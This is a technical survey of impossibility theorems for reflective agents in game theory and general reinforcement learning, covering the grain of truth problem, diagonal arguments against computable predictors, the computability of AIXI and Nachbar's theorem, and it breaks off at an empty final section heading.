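# Impossibility results for reflective agents in reinforcement learning

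## Agents, environments and the guarantees at stake

A reflective agent is a decision-maker that has to reason about agents like itself. It may face an opponent that is also modelling it, or it may have to predict its own actions, at the next move or much later. Such reasoning tends to be circular. If two players each try to predict the other's next move by simulating the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end, so neither ever moves.

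Game theorists and computer scientists have proved a family of impossibility theorems about reflective agents. A typical theorem takes a few properties that each look modest and shows that no agent, or no group of agents, can have all of them together. The properties are guarantees one would like for learning agents: an agent learns to predict the others correctly, play among several such agents settles into an equilibrium, an agent eventually does as well as if it had known the truth from the start, and an agent can rely on its own later behaviour. Most of these theorems come from the theory of learning in repeated games and from general reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error and assume very little about their environments. Players, strategies and payoffs in game theory correspond to agents, policies and rewards in reinforcement learning.

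### One agent and its environment

In the standard formal setting, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out in detail, an agent and an environment interact in a loop. At each time step t, the agent chooses an action from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history, and an environment ν gives the probability of each percept after each history and action.

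Much of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Researchers often also assume that the agent can get back from any state to any other. General reinforcement learning drops both assumptions, as it must for reflective agents. An opponent that learns is not Markov, because its next move can depend on everything it has seen, and an opponent that keeps punishing a mistake may never let the agent recover.

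To keep an infinite sum of rewards finite, the agent discounts. It gives the reward at time t a weight γₜ, where the weights have a finite sum, and Γₜ stands for the sum of all weights from time t on. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then the expected discounted reward still to come, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

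The optimal value, V*(ν | h), is the highest value that any policy can reach. With finitely many actions and percepts, some deterministic policy always reaches it. This becomes a problem later, in games where players should randomise.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead the agent has to look. For a small ε, it is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε, so rewards beyond it carry at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting with γₜ = 0.99ᵗ and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, whatever the agent's age. Under γₜ = 1/t² with the same ε, it is roughly 99 times the agent's age, so it grows without limit.

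The agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent starts from a countable class of candidates and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights summing to 1. The Bayes mixture ξ is the weighted average of the candidates. Write ν(h) for the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h when the agent takes the actions in h. The weight of ν after history h is

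w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that an opponent always shows heads and that the opponent tosses a fair coin. Three heads in a row have probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second, so seeing them raises the agent's probability for "always heads" from 1/2 to 8/9. A single tail would reduce that probability to zero permanently.

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises value in the mixture. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its class includes every computable environment, and it gives an environment whose shortest program has K bits a prior weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. No computer can run AIXI, but one can prove theorems about it as an idealised agent.

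### Several agents in one game

Let n agents act at the same time. The game takes in all n actions and returns a percept to each agent, who sees only its own action and percept. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines an agent's subjective environment as the game combined with the policies of all the other agents. This is an ordinary environment in the sense above, so value, Bayes mixture and posterior weight carry over unchanged. But part of it is made up of other agents, whose policies may depend on their beliefs about that agent.

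A policy is an ε-best response after a history if its value in the agent's subjective environment is within ε of the optimal value there. When every agent's policy is an ε-best response to the others, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium if ε = 0.

Matching pennies is the smallest game in which this becomes awkward. Each agent shows one side of a coin, α or β. Agent 1 wins if the sides match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Each cell gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

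| | Agent 2 shows α | Agent 2 shows β |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shows α | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 shows β | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, since the loser would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both agents choose each side with probability 1/2. In the repeated game, an agent that follows any deterministic pattern loses every round to an opponent that has worked it out.

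### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

An equilibrium is a consistent arrangement of policies, but this definition does not explain how players who start out knowing nothing about one another would reach one. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem in 1993 that gives an answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem in reinforcement learning terms.

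The players repeat one known game forever. Each knows its own payoffs and sees every action the others take. Each holds beliefs about the others' policies, treats those policies as independent of one another, and plays a policy that is optimal given its beliefs. Each player's beliefs must also give positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the actual play, a condition called absolute continuity. Under these conditions, for every ε > 0 there is almost surely a time after which play is ε-close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that with high probability the two give nearly the same probabilities to what happens next.

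The players do not need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. Leike and colleagues wrote that every agent must know that the others are Bayesian, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, later withdrew that requirement as unnecessary.

The simplest way to meet the condition on beliefs is to give the opponents' actual policies some positive weight, however small, known as a "grain of truth". If a mixture ξ gives positive weight c to the true process P, then ξ gives every history at least c times the probability that P gives it, and we say that ξ dominates P. Dominance is slightly stronger than absolute continuity and easier to work with.

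Even a tiny weight is enough for correct prediction. Suppose first that the actual play is one fixed sequence and that the agent always predicts the symbol with the highest probability under its mixture ξ. Whenever the prediction is wrong, ξ had given the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the whole true sequence under ξ at least halves. By dominance, that probability never falls below c. If c = 1/1000, the agent can make at most nine mistakes ever, since a tenth would push the probability down to 1/1024 or less.

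When the actual play is random, the argument uses the ratio ξ(h)/P(h). Under the true process this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Nonnegative martingales converge, and dominance keeps this one at or above c, so its limit is positive. The factor by which the ratio changes at each step must therefore approach 1. That factor is the probability the mixture gave to the latest symbol divided by the true probability, so the two sets of predictions converge. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the stronger result that absolute continuity is sufficient and that the agreement extends to events in the infinite future.

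Leike uses this to derive what he calls on-policy value convergence, which means that the value the agent expects from the policy it follows approaches the value it actually gets. The result must be restricted to the path actually played because all the data come from that path, and the argument doesn't cover what would have happened after an action the agent never took. For example, two players who cooperate forever can predict each other perfectly and still be quite wrong about how the other would respond to a betrayal.

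In matching pennies, the theorem's conclusion requires play that comes to look random, which is odd because a Bayesian always has a deterministic policy among its optimal ones and gains nothing by randomizing. Wyeth and colleagues resolve the conflict by pointing out that those deterministic policies may lie outside the class that the players consider. The impossibility theorems of game theory apply to the question of whether a class can exclude those policies and still be rich enough to be interesting.

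### The grain of truth property

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires a grain of truth, a condition that is harder to meet than it looks. A class of policies has this property only if each player's beliefs cover whatever combination of opponents from the class it faces, and each player's Bayes-optimal policy also belongs to the class. If that policy were outside the class, the other players' beliefs would not cover it, because they extend only over the class.

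Neither the smallest nor the largest classes of policies are of much use. For any Nash equilibrium, the property holds if each player considers only the policy that the other plays in it, but then nobody learns anything. The class of all policies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a small class in between, in an example that goes back to Kalai and Lehrer. In each round, each player either cooperates or defects. A player gets the following rewards, which are chosen for illustration.

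| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

Let πₜ be the policy that cooperates until t rounds have passed or the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class consists of π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, together with π∞, which never defects first.

Whatever prior a player holds over this class, its optimal policy is also in the class. Until somebody defects, the only possible history of each length is cooperation by both players, so the player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever. Once somebody has defected, every policy in the class defects forever. The player is then certain that its opponent will defect, and its best reply is to defect too, which earns 0.2 a round instead of 0. An optimal policy therefore cooperates for some number of rounds and then defects, which is how the class is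 defined.

Some numbers make the choice concrete. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let a player give probability p to π∞ and the rest to π₁₀. In round 10 the other will certainly still cooperate, and the question is whether to strike first. Counting discounted rewards from that round on, defecting yields 1 and then 0.2 for ever, which comes to 2.8 against either opponent. Continuing to cooperate until the other defects yields 6 against π∞ but only 2.22 against π₁₀. Cooperation wins if p is above about 15%, and the player then follows π∞. Below that it follows π₉. (Other timings do worse.)

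The same example shows why the second half of the property matters. If both players hold these beliefs with p = 10%, both follow π₉ and defect in round 10. Neither had thought this possible, so their beliefs contained no grain of truth. Giving every policy in the class a little weight fixes this, because the class contains every policy that such a player might choose. As Leike and colleagues note, two Bayes-optimal players then end up in an equilibrium where either both cooperate forever or both defect from some point on.

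Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last action, breaks the property because, unlike the rest of the class, it forgives. Suppose a player thinks tit-for-tat and π₁₀ equally likely. The best policy in the enlarged class is then to keep cooperating until the other player defects. Counting again from round 10, this yields 6 against tit-for-tat and 2.22 against π₁₀, an average of 4.11. The player does better by defecting once in round 10, cooperating in rounds 11 and 12, and after that cooperating only if the other player cooperated in round 12. Against π₁₀ this collects the reward of 1 just before π₁₀ would have started defecting, and yields 2.458. Against tit-for-tat it restores cooperation after one bad round and yields 5.86, so the average is about 4.16. No member of the enlarged class does as well, so the Bayes-optimal policy must lie outside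 it, and this remains true if the player also spreads a little weight over the other members.

One could add the missing policy, but then the players have to consider opponents who exploit and then make up, and the best replies to those may again be new. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models, and a class of such agents has to include the agents that model it. Finding a large class that is closed in this way is called the grain of truth problem. Only toy examples were known for more than twenty years, until a construction with reflective oracles (randomising oracles that answer questions about machines which may consult the same oracle) produced a large class.

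### Eventual optimality and degrees of computability

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules of their game. An agent that does not know them needs a stronger guarantee than correct prediction along its own path, because the best course of action may be one that it has never tried. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every environment μ in the class,

V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0 as the history h grows,

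where h is the history that π itself produces in μ. There are several versions, which differ in the sense of "→". In the strong version the gap closes with probability 1. In the weak version only its average over time has to do so, and asymptotic optimality in mean asks that the expected gap go to zero. The strong version implies both of the others, but neither of those two implies the other. None of them comes with a rate.

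When several agents interact, asymptotic optimality is closely linked to equilibrium. If each agent's policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in a class that contains its subjective environment, then for every ε > 0 the probability that the agent is playing an ε-best response tends to 1. Asymptotic optimality requires continued exploration. An agent that stops exploring cannot notice changes in parts of the environment it no longer visits, so it has to keep returning to them, each time for as long as its effective horizon. Bayes-optimal agents, including AIXI, do not in general do this.

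The other way to compare the theorems is by how far a computer could carry out what a theorem guarantees. A function is computable if a program can calculate its value or, for a real number such as a probability, approximate it to any requested precision. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising sequence of lower bounds that converges to the value. It is limit-computable if a program's outputs converge to the value, not necessarily from below, even if there is no known time by which they are close.

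The halting problem shows that the computable, lower semicomputable and limit-computable functions are three different classes. Let f(p) be 1 if program p eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. To approximate f(p), one can run p step by step, outputting 0 until it halts and 1 from then on. These outputs never decrease and converge to f(p), so f is lower semicomputable. By Turing's theorem f is not computable, since a 0 might still change to 1 later. Subtracting the outputs from 1 gives approximations that converge to 1 − f from above, so 1 − f is limit-computable, but it is not lower semicomputable.

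AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike proves that it is not even limit-computable, although some limit-computable policies come within any fixed ε of its value. For reflective agents, the level of computability matters for more than practical reasons. If an agent's best policy is harder to compute than the policies it considers possible in others, the agent falls outside its own class, much as the forgiving exploiter did in the prisoner's dilemma.

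### Opponents, next actions and later selves

The circularity that arises between an agent and its opponents can also arise within a single agent. A Bayes-optimal agent normally plans by looking ahead through every possible future and assuming that it will take the best available action at each later step, so it doesn't need to predict its own actions. An agent can instead use a self-model, a probability distribution over its own future actions, and choose the action that looks best if it then behaves as predicted. Self-AIXI, an agent that Wyeth and colleagues analyse, works this way. It needs something like a grain of truth about itself, because its self-model ought to give weight to the policy that results from using that self-model.

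The remaining case is an agent's later selves, which pose no problem in the setting above for two reasons. First, the reward at time k carries the same weight γₖ whenever the agent considers it, so a plan that was optimal at the start is still optimal when the agent carries it out. Second, the environment can affect the agent only through percepts and cannot alter its policy. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it fits a program playing chess much better than it fits a machine that is itself part of the world it acts on. Without these assumptions, an agent may have to plan around a successor with other goals, or decide whether to trust one that reasons exactly as it does.

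## Why no computable learner can predict every computable opponent

In the prisoner's dilemma, once tit-for-tat was added to a small class of policies, the best reply was no longer in the class. With the most natural large class, which contains every policy a computer can carry out, a problem arises before the agent even chooses a reply, because no computable agent can learn to predict all of these policies. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a universal formal method of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the conclusion as a conflict between two demands on a prediction method, that it be computable and that it eventually pick up every computable pattern.

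### The diagonal argument

A computable predictor is a program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs a probability that the next symbol is 1. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running it on the symbols so far, then appending a 1 if it gives 1 a probability below 1/2 and a 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it using only the predictor's code and an instruction to reverse its answer. But the predictor never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2.

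Laplace's rule makes a simple test case. After n symbols, k of them 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (k+1)/(n+2).

| Step | Sequence so far | Probability of 1 | Symbol appended | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The resulting sequence alternates, and Laplace's rule never learns this pattern because it only counts symbols. The rule gives the first five symbols a total probability of 1/60, and each further symbol at least halves that. The probability therefore falls toward zero, whereas under a prior with a grain of truth, dominance would give the probability of the true sequence a positive lower bound. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the general result that every computable prior assigns probability zero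 to some computable sequence.

Adding the missing pattern to the predictor does not help. Suppose a new predictor gives weight 1/2 to Laplace's rule and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the sequence alternates, starting with 0. Its first probability for a 1 is 1/4, so its diagonal sequence starts with 1, which rules out the new hypothesis. The sequence then continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, which is again a simple pattern that the predictor fails to predict.

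A program can approximate a computable probability to any accuracy, but it can't always establish that the probability is exactly 1/2. An estimate accurate to within 0.01 is enough. If the opponent always outputs a symbol whose estimated probability is at most 1/2, the predictor's probability for the true symbol never exceeds 0.51, so the predictor still never learns.

### Two programs that simulate each other

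In matching pennies, the predictor is agent 1, who wins by showing the same side as agent 2. Let agent 2 be a program that runs agent 1's program on the history and then shows the other side. If agent 1 is deterministic, agent 2 wins every round. Agent 1 may gather any amount of evidence about its opponent, but agent 2 has the same history and will reproduce whatever agent 1 concludes from it. Agent 1 could toss a fair coin and win half the rounds on average, but this protects its reward without improving its predictions. (Randomising is also how reflective oracles deal with the diagonal program, as a later section explains.)

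Agent 2 can also be beaten. In *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) prove that in games such as rock-paper-scissors, every computable strategy has a computable best response, which is to run the opponent's program and play the winning reply. Matching pennies is a game of this kind. So for every program there is another that beats it, and the difficulty arises when two programs each try to run the other and play the winning reply.

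Suppose agent 1 runs agent 2's program and copies the answer, while agent 2 runs agent 1's program and reverses the answer. In round 1, this starts the endless chain of simulations described at the outset, because every call receives the same empty history. If each program computed only the other's move from the previous round, each call would receive a shorter history, and a fixed opening move would end the chain.

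Better programming could not make both agents succeed, because agent 1's side would have to be both the same as agent 2's and different from it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this kind of situation to the liar paradox, a sentence that is true only if it is false.

A time limit stops the loop but favours the agent with more time. Suppose agent 1 gives up after a thousand steps and shows α, while agent 2 gives up after a million. Agent 2 can simulate agent 1 to the point where agent 1 gives up, predict α and show β. The time limit has made agent 1 an ordinary computable policy, and agent 2 is its diagonal opponent.

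### How complex a predictor has to be

A weaker goal is to predict only the simple sequences. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines what this requires. Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor learns a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

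A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning. But Legg proves that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n. The proof again uses the diagonal sequence, whose program is longer than the predictor's by only a constant, the length of the reversing instruction. If that instruction took 50 bits, for example, a 1,000-bit predictor would fail on some sequence of complexity at most 1,050 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits would therefore need more than n − 50 bits.

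This bound is nearly tight. Legg constructs a predictor that learns all these sequences and has a length of about n bits plus a term that grows like log n. It contains the number h of programs of up to n bits that produce symbols forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, then predicts using one whose output matches the sequence so far. For each n, some program contains the correct value of h, but no algorithm can compute h for every n.

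Legg also shows that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn certain individual sequences whose complexity is only slightly above n. These sequences are extremely slow to compute. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the kth symbol in fewer than 2ᵏ steps. After seeing k symbols, it runs every program of up to k bits for 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first that fits. The same result holds with any faster-growing computable function in place of 2ᵏ. Since nobody could run an opponent that exceeds such limits for long, the required length is probably less of a practical obstacle than the required time. The short predictor runs far longer than the programs it predicts, so Legg's guarantee does not cover an opponent that runs as long as the predictor does.

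Finally, Legg proves that for n beyond some threshold, a consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first such predictor it found. That program would have to contain the number n, which takes only about log n bits, so it would describe the predictor in far fewer than the n bits that such a predictor requires. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. Someone might still find such a predictor by experiment, but they could not prove that they had. Legg applies these conclusions to reinforcement learners too, since an agent has to predict rewards to choose between actions.

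### The mixture over all computable environments

There are only countably many programs, so a Bayes mixture over all computable environments exists, and by dominance it learns to predict every one of them. By the diagonal argument, this mixture cannot be computable. If it were, its diagonal sequence would also be computable, so the mixture would both learn to predict that sequence and fail to predict it.

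The calculation fails at its first step, listing exactly those programs that always return an answer. If a computer could list exactly the programs that return a number for every number they are given, one could write a new program that, given i, runs the ith program on i and adds 1. The new program always returns a number, so it should be on the list. But it differs from the ith program on input i, for every i, so it cannot be on the list.

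Ray Solomonoff, who proposed this approach to prediction in 1964, and Leonid Levin, who later made it rigorous, avoided this problem by including programs that stall. A computer can list all programs, and one that may stall leaves some probability unassigned. The mixture over this larger class is lower semicomputable, because a computer can run all the programs in parallel and add up probabilities as outputs appear. The mixture also belongs to this class, which the diagonal argument seemed to rule out. AIXI uses the corresponding mixture for environments that respond to actions.

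The mixture only partly escapes the diagonal argument, because prediction requires a division. The probability of the next symbol is the mixture's probability for the longer string divided by its probability for the shorter one, and lower bounds on two numbers give no lower bound on their quotient. Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to show that the predictions are not lower semicomputable. If they were, one could compute a sequence that repeats 1 until the predictor's rising lower bound shows a probability above 1/2 for another 1, then has a 0, and then starts the process again. Each run of 1s ends because the mixture learns every computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence is also computable, so the mixture should learn it too, but the predictor gives the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 at infinitely many places.

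So the predictions are only limit-computable, and it is hard to see how an agent could use them, because in each round it has to stop refining its estimate at some point and act. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the agent is using a computable predictor, which fails on a diagonal sequence of its own. Different stopping rules may also fail on different sequences. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that when agents approximate the same ideal prior in different ways, the same evidence may drive them towards maximal disagreement.

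*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies the diagonal argument to AIXI itself. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment could simulate it, giving reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would and reward 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI's prior gives this environment some weight, say 1/1000. As AIXI follows its policy and receives no reward, the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below 1/1000. But the expected value of deviating stays at least 1/1000, because the environment assigned probability 1 to every percept so far and has therefore lost no weight. AIXI would then deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction, so AIXI is not computable.

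An agent built on this mixture therefore falls outside its own class. AIXI's environment is computable when the game and its opponents are computable. If an opponent is another AIXI, the environment is generally not computable, and AIXI's beliefs are then not guaranteed to contain a grain of truth.

### Why choosing costs more than predicting

Leike and Hutter place AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the oracles a computer would need to solve them. Level Δ₁ contains the computable functions. Level Δ₂ contains the limit-computable functions, which a computer could calculate with an oracle for the halting problem. Level Δ₃ contains those it could calculate with an oracle that also answers halting questions about machines equipped with the first oracle, and so on. The table gives the lowest level at which they show that a suitable policy exists for an agent with an infinite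 horizon and discounting.

| | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, counting all rewards received | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), a companion paper, places Solomonoff's prior in the same hierarchy, with its predictions at Δ₂. The upper bound for exact choice is thus one level above prediction, because of ties. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, and a program's estimates for the first are 0.51, 0.499, 0.5001 and so on, while those for the second stay at 0.5. The estimates converge, but the action that looks better may keep changing forever. To settle on one action, the program would have to establish that the values are equal, which it cannot do from any finite number of estimates.

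An agent that accepts a small loss ε avoids this. It can keep its current choice unless the other action's estimate is higher by more than, say, ε/2. Since the estimates converge, it will switch only finitely often. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the restriction is minor.

The original definition of AIXI is even harder to compute because it counts only rewards in futures that never end. Programs that stall correspond to environments that end. This version of AIXI would choose a tiny reward followed by no further reward, forever, over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the environment. If all rewards count, the total can only rise as the agent looks further ahead, which makes the total easier to approximate. The proof that AIXI is not limit-computable applies to the original definition with particular choices of the universal machine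 that sets the prior.

Even an ε-optimal choice can require solving the halting problem. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever, while action β gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. If the universal machine gives this environment enough weight, the values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8, so the action chosen by any agent within 1/9 of the optimum reveals whether the program halts. This example does not work for a machine that gives the environment negligible weight.

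Playing well can be uncomputable even when the opponent is known. Dargaj and Simonsen study players who care about their long-run average payoff and face one computable opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, some such opponents have a best response but no computable one. Roughly, the opponent can pose questions about whether programs halt and with what output, and punish a wrong answer once its own simulation has run long enough to reveal the error. A player can predict the opponent's next move by running its program, but playing well requires answers that no program can give in every case. Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang had earlier found a fast-running opponent in the same game against which no computable strategy is even approximately best in the long run. Discounting removes the approximate version of the problem because punishments beyond the effective horizon hardly matter. This is why the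 top right entry in the table is Δ₁.

### A stronger oracle moves the gap

With an oracle for the halting problem, an agent could calculate the predictions of Solomonoff's mixture and learn to predict every computable opponent. But an opponent with the same oracle could run the agent's predictor and do the opposite. Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal proofs repeat in this way at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting series of machine types, in which type B can solve the halting problem for type A, and type C for both, but no type can solve it for itself.

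Some classes of policies are too limited for the argument to apply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the policies that defect forever after a fixed time or a first betrayal form a class that contains its own best replies, but none of them can run another player's program and reverse its answer. If a class contains every computable policy, its universal learner is not computable. Expanding the class to include everything computable with the learner's oracle adds that learner, but it also adds opponents that can reverse the learner's predictions. A learner for the expanded class needs an oracle one level higher.

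## Nachbar's theorem: learning to predict an opponent conflicts with responding optimally

The economist John Nachbar showed that two agents may fail to reach an equilibrium even if they have the unlimited computing power needed to learn to predict every computable opponent. An agent needs a flexible policy to benefit from its predictions, but in many games the other agent will have been certain that it would not face such a policy. Nachbar (1997), *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved this mainly for agents that optimise exactly, and *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005) extended it to agents that only come close. Two earlier working papers with the same titles, Nachbar (1996) and Nachbar (2003), contain the full arguments.

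Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that the agents' beliefs are compatible from the start. Nachbar's theorem is an obstacle to replacing this assumption with a proof that open-minded agents learn to predict each other.

### Three policies in matching pennies

Nachbar gives an example using matching pennies. Suppose each agent believes that the other tosses a fair coin in every round, always shows α, or always shows β, and gives each possibility some weight. If each agent does follow one of these policies, each soon predicts the other as well as anyone could. But none of the three policies is a best response to these beliefs, because they all ignore what the opponent does. An agent with these beliefs should plan to learn which side its opponent favours, if any, and choose its own moves accordingly.

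One optimal policy for agent 1, who wins if the sides match, is to guess in round 1 and then keep showing whatever side agent 2 showed in that round. Agent 2 can do the reverse and keep showing the opposite of agent 1's first side. Suppose both show α in round 1. From round 2 on, agent 1 shows α and agent 2 shows β, so agent 1 loses every round. Agent 2's α followed by a β rules out both constant policies, so agent 1 becomes certain that agent 2 is tossing a fair coin, and further βs cannot change this belief. Since every action is equally good against a fair coin, agent 1 has no reason to stop showing α.

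The agents would be in equilibrium if both tossed coins. But an agent will consider coin tossing optimal throughout the game only if it gives no weight to the two constant policies. The agents' beliefs would then have to be in equilibrium before the first round.

### The conditions on beliefs

The theorem concerns two sets of policies, one for each agent, and each set contains policies that the other agent considers possible. We call the two sets together the class.

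Learnability requires that whenever both agents follow policies from the class, each agent's forecasts of the other's next action become accurate along the path of play. If an agent chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, an accurate forecast gives each action a probability of 50%. The 2005 version allows inaccurate forecasts if the share of rounds in which they occur tends to zero. Every countable class is learnable, since an agent can give each policy in it a positive weight. Some uncountable classes are learnable too, such as the policies that show α with a fixed probability q in every round, for all q between 0 and 1.

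Caution and symmetry prevent anyone from choosing the policy class to get the result they want. Under caution, an agent that considers a policy possible also considers its trivial variants possible. These do the same calculation but relabel the output, for example by playing β wherever the original plays α. Under symmetry, if agent 1 might do a certain calculation, agent 2 might do it too. Together, the two conditions imply that for any deterministic policy in one agent's set, and any rule that assigns a reply to each action, the other agent's set contains a policy that always plays the assigned reply to the action the first policy takes at the same time.

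Purity requires that for every randomising policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomising policy takes with more than some fixed probability. For instance, if the class contains the policy of tossing a fair coin, it must also contain some deterministic policy. Nachbar defends this on grounds of simplicity, because a randomising policy can be seen as a deterministic pattern with coin tosses added.

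The last condition, consistency, requires that for every ε > 0, each agent has a policy in its own set that is within ε of optimal given its beliefs, after every history that it considers possible. If this fails, an optimising agent will play a policy outside its set, which the learnability condition does not cover.

In matching pennies it is easy to satisfy all the conditions but one. "Diverse" in the table stands for caution, symmetry and purity together.

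| Policies considered possible | Learnable | Diverse | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin only | yes | no | yes |
| Fair coin, always α, always β | yes | yes | no |
| All policies | no | yes | yes |

### The conditions on the game

The theorem applies only to games in which prediction matters. An action is weakly dominant if no other action does better, whatever the opponent does. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. An impatient agent with such an action can repeat it forever without needing to predict its opponent.

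For patient agents, Nachbar compares the pure-action maxmin with the minmax. The pure-action maxmin is the most an agent can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. The minmax is the lowest reward to which an opponent can hold an agent that knows the opponent's probabilities and responds optimally. In matching pennies, an agent that plays a fixed side can lose, so the maxmin is 0. The opponent can hold the agent to 1/2, but no lower, by tossing a fair coin, so the minmax is 1/2.

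The 2005 theorem gives two conditions under which no class is learnable, diverse and consistent, whatever the agents believe. If the maxmin is below the minmax for both agents, the result holds however patient they are. If neither agent has a weakly dominant action, it holds for all discount factors below some threshold that depends on the game.

Matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, battle of the sexes and many coordination games meet the condition for patient agents. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because with the rewards used earlier, defecting guarantees 0.2, which is also the lowest reward an opponent can force on a player. Yet adding tit-for-tat to a small class of policies for that game changed the best response to a policy outside the class, so the conflict can also arise in games that the theorem doesn't cover.

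Neither part covers patient agents in games such as the usual version of chicken. In that game, no action is dominant for either driver, but by swerving, each can guarantee itself exactly the reward that the other could hold it down to. A patient driver might accept that reward forever because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that deviating would lead to a worse one. Nachbar could not extend the proof to these cases, but knew of no example among them in which all the conditions on beliefs hold together.

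### The proof in matching pennies

Caution and symmetry imply that for every deterministic policy π in agent 1's set, agent 2's set contains a policy that shows the opposite side from π in every round. Nachbar calls such a policy an evil twin of π, and π wins nothing against it.

Suppose agent 1 follows π and agent 2 follows the twin. Both policies are in the class, so agent 1's forecasts become accurate. Say that it has reached a stretch of play in which it always gives at least 99% to the side that agent 2 is about to show. It then gives a probability of at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, to the next twenty rounds going exactly as they will go, with a loss in each. If the discount factor is 0.9, everything after those twenty rounds carries about 12% of the remaining weight. Even if agent 1 expects to win every round after that, and every round in the remaining 18% of cases, the value it expects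 from π is at most

0.88 × 0.18 + 0.12 ≈ 0.28.

Tossing a fair coin has an expected value of 1/2 against any opponent. So under agent 1's own beliefs, the value of π is now at least 0.2 below the optimum, and π cannot have been a best response.

The argument holds even if agent 2 does not follow the twin. Learnability requires agent 1 to give positive probability to every history that the two policies could produce, and a policy that satisfies consistency must remain nearly optimal after every such history. The same argument applies to every deterministic policy π in the set, so none of them satisfies consistency.

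The remaining case is a policy that randomises. If such a policy is exactly optimal, the actions it mixes must be equally good, so a deterministic policy that takes only those actions is also optimal. By purity, the set contains such a deterministic policy, but the argument above shows that it is not optimal. The randomising policy therefore cannot be exactly optimal either.

The proof uses a twenty-round window because in other games a patient agent might accept losses it correctly predicts in exchange for later gains it wrongly expects. If its forecasts are accurate for enough rounds, discounting makes the gains it expects afterward too small to matter.

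### What the 2005 version added

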